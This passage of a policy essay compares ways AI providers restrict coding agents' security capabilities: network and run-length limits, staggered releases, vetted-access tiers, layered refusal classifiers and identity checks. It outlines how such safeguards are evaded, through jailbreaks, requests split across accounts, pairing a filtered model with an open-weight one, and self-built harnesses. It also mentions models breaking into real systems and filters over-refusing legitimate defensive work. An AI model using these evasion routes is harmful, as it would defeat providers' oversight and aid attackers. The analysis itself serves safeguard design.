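The usual reply is that a provider can give verified defenders full tools. This would restore the advantage they lose under a general ban, and experience with OSS Scanner suggests that it need not involve much paperwork. A curl maintainer applied at the end of October by proposing a small change to the scanner's public list of projects, and the results arrived on 5 November. Anthropic only had to know who maintains curl and did not have to judge anyone's intentions.

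Anthropic runs the scanner itself and sends maintainers the results without giving them any tools. This keeps the tools from people who would misuse them, but it leaves maintainers with the testing and repair, which they already lacked time for. An exception to the limits would help them only if it covered that work as well as finding flaws.

Well-known projects can get exceptions to a ban most easily. A company with private code may not want to hand it to an AI provider for scanning, and the maintainer of an obscure library may not know that the programme exists. Most programmers who fix security flaws do not think of themselves as defenders. They upgrade a library after a warning, a test fails, and they ask an agent for help. They would not apply for special access for that, so the ban would still apply to them.

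### The cheapest limit

Restricting network access hurts developers least, as long as they can install packages before the agent starts. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 203 real library upgrades in *Update from Hell*. GPT-5.5 solved 100 of them in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and 99 in Codex, although it consulted documentation or release notes in only 18 runs with Copilot and 97 with Codex. It learned much more from reading the installed library and running tests, which it did in most runs with every harness.

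Some evidence points the other way. Luo and colleagues also gave agents written advice to read the migration documentation, update the affected code everywhere and test the result. The advice raised the number of solved upgrades by 15% in Copilot and 6% in Codex, though it is unclear which part helped. Documentation, like the packages, can also be saved to disk beforehand. No experiment appears to have compared the same agents with and without network access, but OpenAI and Anthropic both block it by default in their local sandboxes, which suggests that most programming doesn't depend on it.

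A limit on run length does little harm to small repairs. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which capping the number of turns cut costs by 24% to 68% and barely changed the success rate. A limit does more harm to upgrades. About a third of the unaided runs in Chen and colleagues' study hit the 100-step cap, and in Luo and colleagues' study, which allowed an hour per upgrade, running out of time contributed to 15% of the failures. Any fixed cap will also become more restrictive as METR's time horizons lengthen and programmers hand over longer jobs.

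Of the three limits, a ban on code execution harms security work the most, because the AI can no longer run a debugger, replay a crash or test a patch. For ordinary bugs, the ban may mean only a few fewer correct patches in a hundred, but developers would have to spend time testing the rest themselves. Limiting network access would inconvenience the fewest customers, but it would also barely hinder anyone searching open-source code for flaws.

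## What laboratories restricted instead

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted several models because of how well they could find or exploit security flaws. The companies delayed release through one channel, blocked certain requests or chose who could use the models, but neither removed code execution from its coding products.

### Codex first, the API later

The nearest precedent for the proposal is OpenAI's staggered release of two programming models. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT customers access to GPT-5.2-Codex in every version of Codex but kept the model off the API. It promised API users access "in the coming weeks" (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same order, starting on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.2-Codex reached the API on 14 January, after 27 days, and GPT-5.3-Codex on 24 February,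 after 19 days.

OpenAI gave safety as the reason, without much detail. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has a High and a Critical level for dangerous abilities. GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached High for cybersecurity, but OpenAI was planning as though each new model might. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High, and the first it had trained directly to identify vulnerabilities. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI again promised to enable API access "safely". It did not explain in either announcement why the API needed more work than Codex. One likely reason is that a Codex subscriber is usually one person, while an API account may belong to a company whose product passes on requests from thousands of strangers.

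Safety was probably not the only reason GPT-5.2-Codex reached Codex before the API. Willison notes in *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* that some earlier Codex models had too. The new element in December was an invitation-only programme that offered vetted security professionals more permissive models.

OpenAI's choice of channels resembled the proposal, but its products kept their tools. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the usual Codex sandbox, in which the agent can run commands and the user can turn on network access. OpenAI advertised the model's ability to work for long periods, citing two games it had built and improved by itself over millions of tokens. On 10 February, OpenAI did the reverse of the proposal by giving API customers a hosted command line and network access for their containers while still withholding GPT-5.3-Codex from them.

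The December announcement describes a bug hunt that this release order would not have hindered. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, was using Codex and other coding agents to study a critical flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. MacPherson first asked the model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to read the patch and identify the flaw it repaired, then tried asking many more times, but neither approach worked. MacPherson then had Codex set up a local test environment, reason about where an attacker might get in, and fuzz the software with malformed inputs. This produced unexpected behaviour, which led within a week to the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Of the three methods, a ban on execution would have blocked only the one that worked.

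Mozilla takes a median of nineteen days to get a published fix into a released version of Firefox, so a delay of that length could in principle allow time for one round of patches. But it would affect only people without access to Codex, which anyone could get by paying for ChatGPT.

### Choosing the customers

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly in April 2026, giving access only to selected organisations, including Mozilla and several security companies. Those organisations could use the model with full tools, as Mozilla did when its agents built and attacked Firefox.

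Two months later, Anthropic began selling a model of this kind more widely by offering it in two versions, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and is for the public, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic approves. Anthropic kept this split with version 5.2 in November.

OpenAI built a similar access programme for defenders, Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. Blue gives them OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Red needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise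 Daybreak onboarding*.

The strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, appeared on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, through both the API and Codex. So OpenAI no longer withheld API access, even for a model far better at exploitation than GPT-5.3-Codex. It apparently cared less about how customers reached the model once it had vetted them.

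| Model | Released | Who could use it at first | What others had to do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Paying ChatGPT customers, in Codex | API access, for 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Paying ChatGPT customers, in Codex | API access, for 19 days |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | The whole model |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | June 2026 | Fable: the public; Mythos: approved organisations | Help with requests that Fable's safeguards block |
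| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | The public | Proofs of concept and other advanced security work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The whole model |

### Astra without the proof of concept

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful comparison, because OpenAI released it to the public after rating it Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

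OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert tests that contributed to this rating. Astra worked in the ordinary Codex harness with web access, debuggers, and the source code and builds of each target. It could start up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not make suggestions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the released browser's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

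Astra had all three abilities that the proposal would withhold, and OpenAI's summary of the rating includes the condition "with the right tools and access". In the public version, OpenAI restricted what people could ask for rather than those tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits.

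Several layers enforce this:

1. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that its policy forbids.
2. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity at all.
3. If it does, a second model reads the conversation, decides what kind of help Astra is giving and blocks anything too risky.
4. For higher-risk uses, another system watches the model's internal activity and pauses the output if a harmful answer seems to be on its way.
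5. Accounts that keep triggering these checks may face stricter refusals, lose access to advanced cyber abilities or be closed.

OpenAI measured how often Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed security tasks with these safeguards on, and how much Daybreak Blue changed that.

| Task | Sol, public | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, public | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
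| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Refusing to write proofs of concept and banning code execution both make it harder to confirm a vulnerability, but an execution ban also prevents the model from testing a repair. In the FreeBSD flaw, the code accepted 400 bytes into a space for 96. If an execution ban were the only safeguard, the model could write the oversized request but couldn't send it to a test server, compile the repaired code or run the project's tests. The public Astra can compile the repair and run the tests, but is supposed to refuse to write the request.

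For a single flaw, refusing to write a proof-of-concept exploit probably hinders a novice more than limiting code execution does. Writing one may take expert knowledge and dozens of attempts, while running a finished one takes minutes, and a chat model can explain how. The refusal doesn't hinder ordinary programmers who are upgrading a library, because they don't need an exploit.

A proof of concept is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test, though. A careful programmer who repairs an overflow adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. For a memory error, the natural test is an input that triggers the flaw, and that input is also a proof of concept. A filter can't block it without making the repair harder to check.

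An attacker can also divide the work between models. The public Astra can report a suspicious length check during a code review, and an open-weight model can then write the input that triggers the flaw. This would often work because GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at triggering flaws, though it would help less with writing exploits.

### Wording against wiring

Unlike a limit on tools, a filter depends on how the user phrases a request. Attackers get around filters with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request or persuade the model to answer it. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten jailbreaks would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

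That overstates the danger, because OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that also check each conversation. One answer is also far from enough to build an exploit, which needs the model's help over hundreds of steps. Four outside companies tried to break the whole system and found no jailbreak that OpenAI considered serious enough. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has taken measures against them.

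Filters work on the API because every request for a proof of concept and every answer passes through the provider's servers. This is a large advantage over limits on tools, and it probably explains why both companies chose filters. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes API safeguards that watch for suspicious activity and can cut off access. An attacker who left Codex for a home-made harness would escape any ban on execution in Codex, but filters would still apply to their requests.

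OpenAI's filters also restrict autonomy, but narrowly. For users outside its access programme, they cover "scaled agentic vulnerability research", meaning large automated searches for flaws. These users can still leave Astra working overnight on a large rewrite, but it may be blocked if they point it at thousands of files to look for vulnerabilities. This restricts programmers much less than a cap on every long run would.

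Enforcing it requires recognising a vulnerability search that a user has split into small requests. OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A scanner like Fort's, which asks brief, separate questions about each file, looks to the provider like many ordinary code reviews. Grouping requests by account helps, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

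### What filters stop by mistake

Filters also catch people who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company warned that it might automatically send requests with "elevated cyber risk" to the older GPT-5.2. A developer whose request was misjudged could apply for trusted access or report the mistake. Rerouting is a mild penalty because the developer can keep working with a slightly weaker model.

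Astra's safeguards can be more disruptive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned two days before the release that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that looks for agents exceeding their instructions, not for malicious users. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the agent's actions and let it continue, but on the API the task ends. OpenAI does not say how often legitimate work is interrupted, so outsiders cannot compare the disruption with that of a fixed cap on run length. A false alarm that ends an overnight job does a programmer much the same harm as a cap would, though a cap is predictable.

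If suspicious activity on an API account passes a threshold and the customer has not labelled its end users separately, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model, including for users who had nothing to do with the activity. The suspension ends after seven days, and the customer can appeal to regain access sooner. OpenAI expects this to affect a small portion of traffic.

Even an accurate filter would mostly stop innocent people, because so few programmers are attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one coding session in 10,000 is a malicious bug hunt, and that a filter catches all of those but also wrongly stops one innocent session in 1,000. It would stop about ten innocent sessions for each malicious one. Most of the sessions it stops will be innocent unless its false-alarm rate is lower than the share of malicious sessions.

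Defenders meet these errors most often because their requests look most like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safeguards could "also block legitimate defensive work". Some of that work moves to other laboratories' models, as when the OCaml maintainer switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused to help.

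Providers can learn to block fewer legitimate requests with practice, but the burden of a ban on tools is harder to reduce. Anthropic reported 55% fewer blocked requests for Fable 5.2. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or whether the change helped any attackers. But it suggests that much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary, at least in Anthropic's judgement.

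### Where OpenAI did restrict tools

OpenAI imposed restrictions much closer to the proposal on its own staff. On 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it announced stricter controls on work with its more capable models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says these include isolated test environments, sandboxed execution, and restricted network and tool access. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Anthropic likewise took its cyber tests offline after its models had broken into real systems.

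OpenAI meant these restrictions to address a different danger, that the model itself might attack someone. Its models had got into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Researchers could still test exploits inside the sandbox. The controls also applied to OpenAI's own machines and staff, which made them far easier to impose than the same limits on customers.

When OpenAI first launched Codex cloud in 2025, the agent had no internet access, and customers could not turn it on. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI did this to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered feedback. Users replied that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. Some, for example, had forgotten to install a package during setup, and the agent could not download it. OpenAI gave them the choice in June 2025. A company that imposed a permanent network limit to slow vulnerability discovery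 would face the same complaints and have a weaker answer, because the limit would not be there to protect the user.

Nothing in the system cards suggests that OpenAI considers fixed limits on tools or run length part of its defence against misuse. The product safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex are a sandbox and a network setting, and users can loosen both. For Astra, OpenAI describes refusals, monitors, action against accounts, trusted access and its own security, but no maximum run time or ban on running programs. Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time through Chat Completions, an older interface, but this is a limitation of the interface rather than a safeguard, and customers can use the newer Responses API instead.

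If anything, OpenAI was adding autonomy. The July versions of its API models came with a trial feature for coordinating several agents. OpenAI also introduced a monthly spending cap that month, but customers set it themselves.

### Tools that follow identity

A provider could combine the two approaches by placing some of the three limits on its coding agent for anonymous customers and lifting them for customers whose identity it has checked.

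Combining filters with tool limits is attractive partly because they fail in different ways. A clever prompt can get past a filter but can't switch on a command line the provider has removed, so an attacker using a hosted agent would have to get past both. Verified defenders would keep the debuggers and test runs they need for repair, so the scheme would also create the gap in ability between defenders and attackers that Landolt and colleagues found to matter.

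OpenAI already limits each Daybreak Blue approval to a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. Individuals may need a verified identity, hardware security keys and OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, a customer must also list the internet addresses that its requests will come from. This limits who can call the model and makes a stolen key less useful elsewhere, but it does not limit what an agent can reach.

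Tying tools to a customer's identity works in chat and hosted agents, but not where customers run their own tools. OpenAI tells API customers that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope", and advises them to check each tool call and enforce their own boundaries. An unverified customer who built their own harness would have the same debugger as a verified one, so the provider has to rely on filtering requests instead.

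It would also be hard to decide which tools to reserve for verified users. Suppose the unverified version allowed tests, which programmers need to run, but blocked debuggers, fuzzers and sanitizers. An agent that can run a test can usually run a short script, and a few lines of Python can feed random inputs to a program. Blocking all execution would prevent this, but the whole burden would fall on the people least likely to apply for verification, such as the programmer with six failing tests after a library upgrade.

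Verification can exclude legitimate users and still fail to prevent misuse. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions, which would shut out an honest maintainer who lives in one. A volunteer may not want to give an AI company identity documents to fix a bug. Misuse remains possible because an employee of an approved company can abuse the tools, and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

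Identity checks seem better suited to limiting scale than to limiting execution. A monthly cap on use fails when one person opens 20 accounts, and an identity check makes that much harder. A provider could let everyone run their tests and ask for verification only when an account wants hundreds of parallel agents or very heavy use. Few programmers upgrading a library would reach that threshold, but a search like the thousand-run one on OpenBSD would. Unlike a ban on execution, this limit could also cover local agents and the API, because the provider can count each account's use wherever the tools run. Large software companies would also need verification, but they can prove their identity most easily.

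A cap on runs would do little to stop someone from exploiting a flaw revealed by a newly published patch, because this takes only a few runs, and any cap high enough for ordinary programming would allow them.
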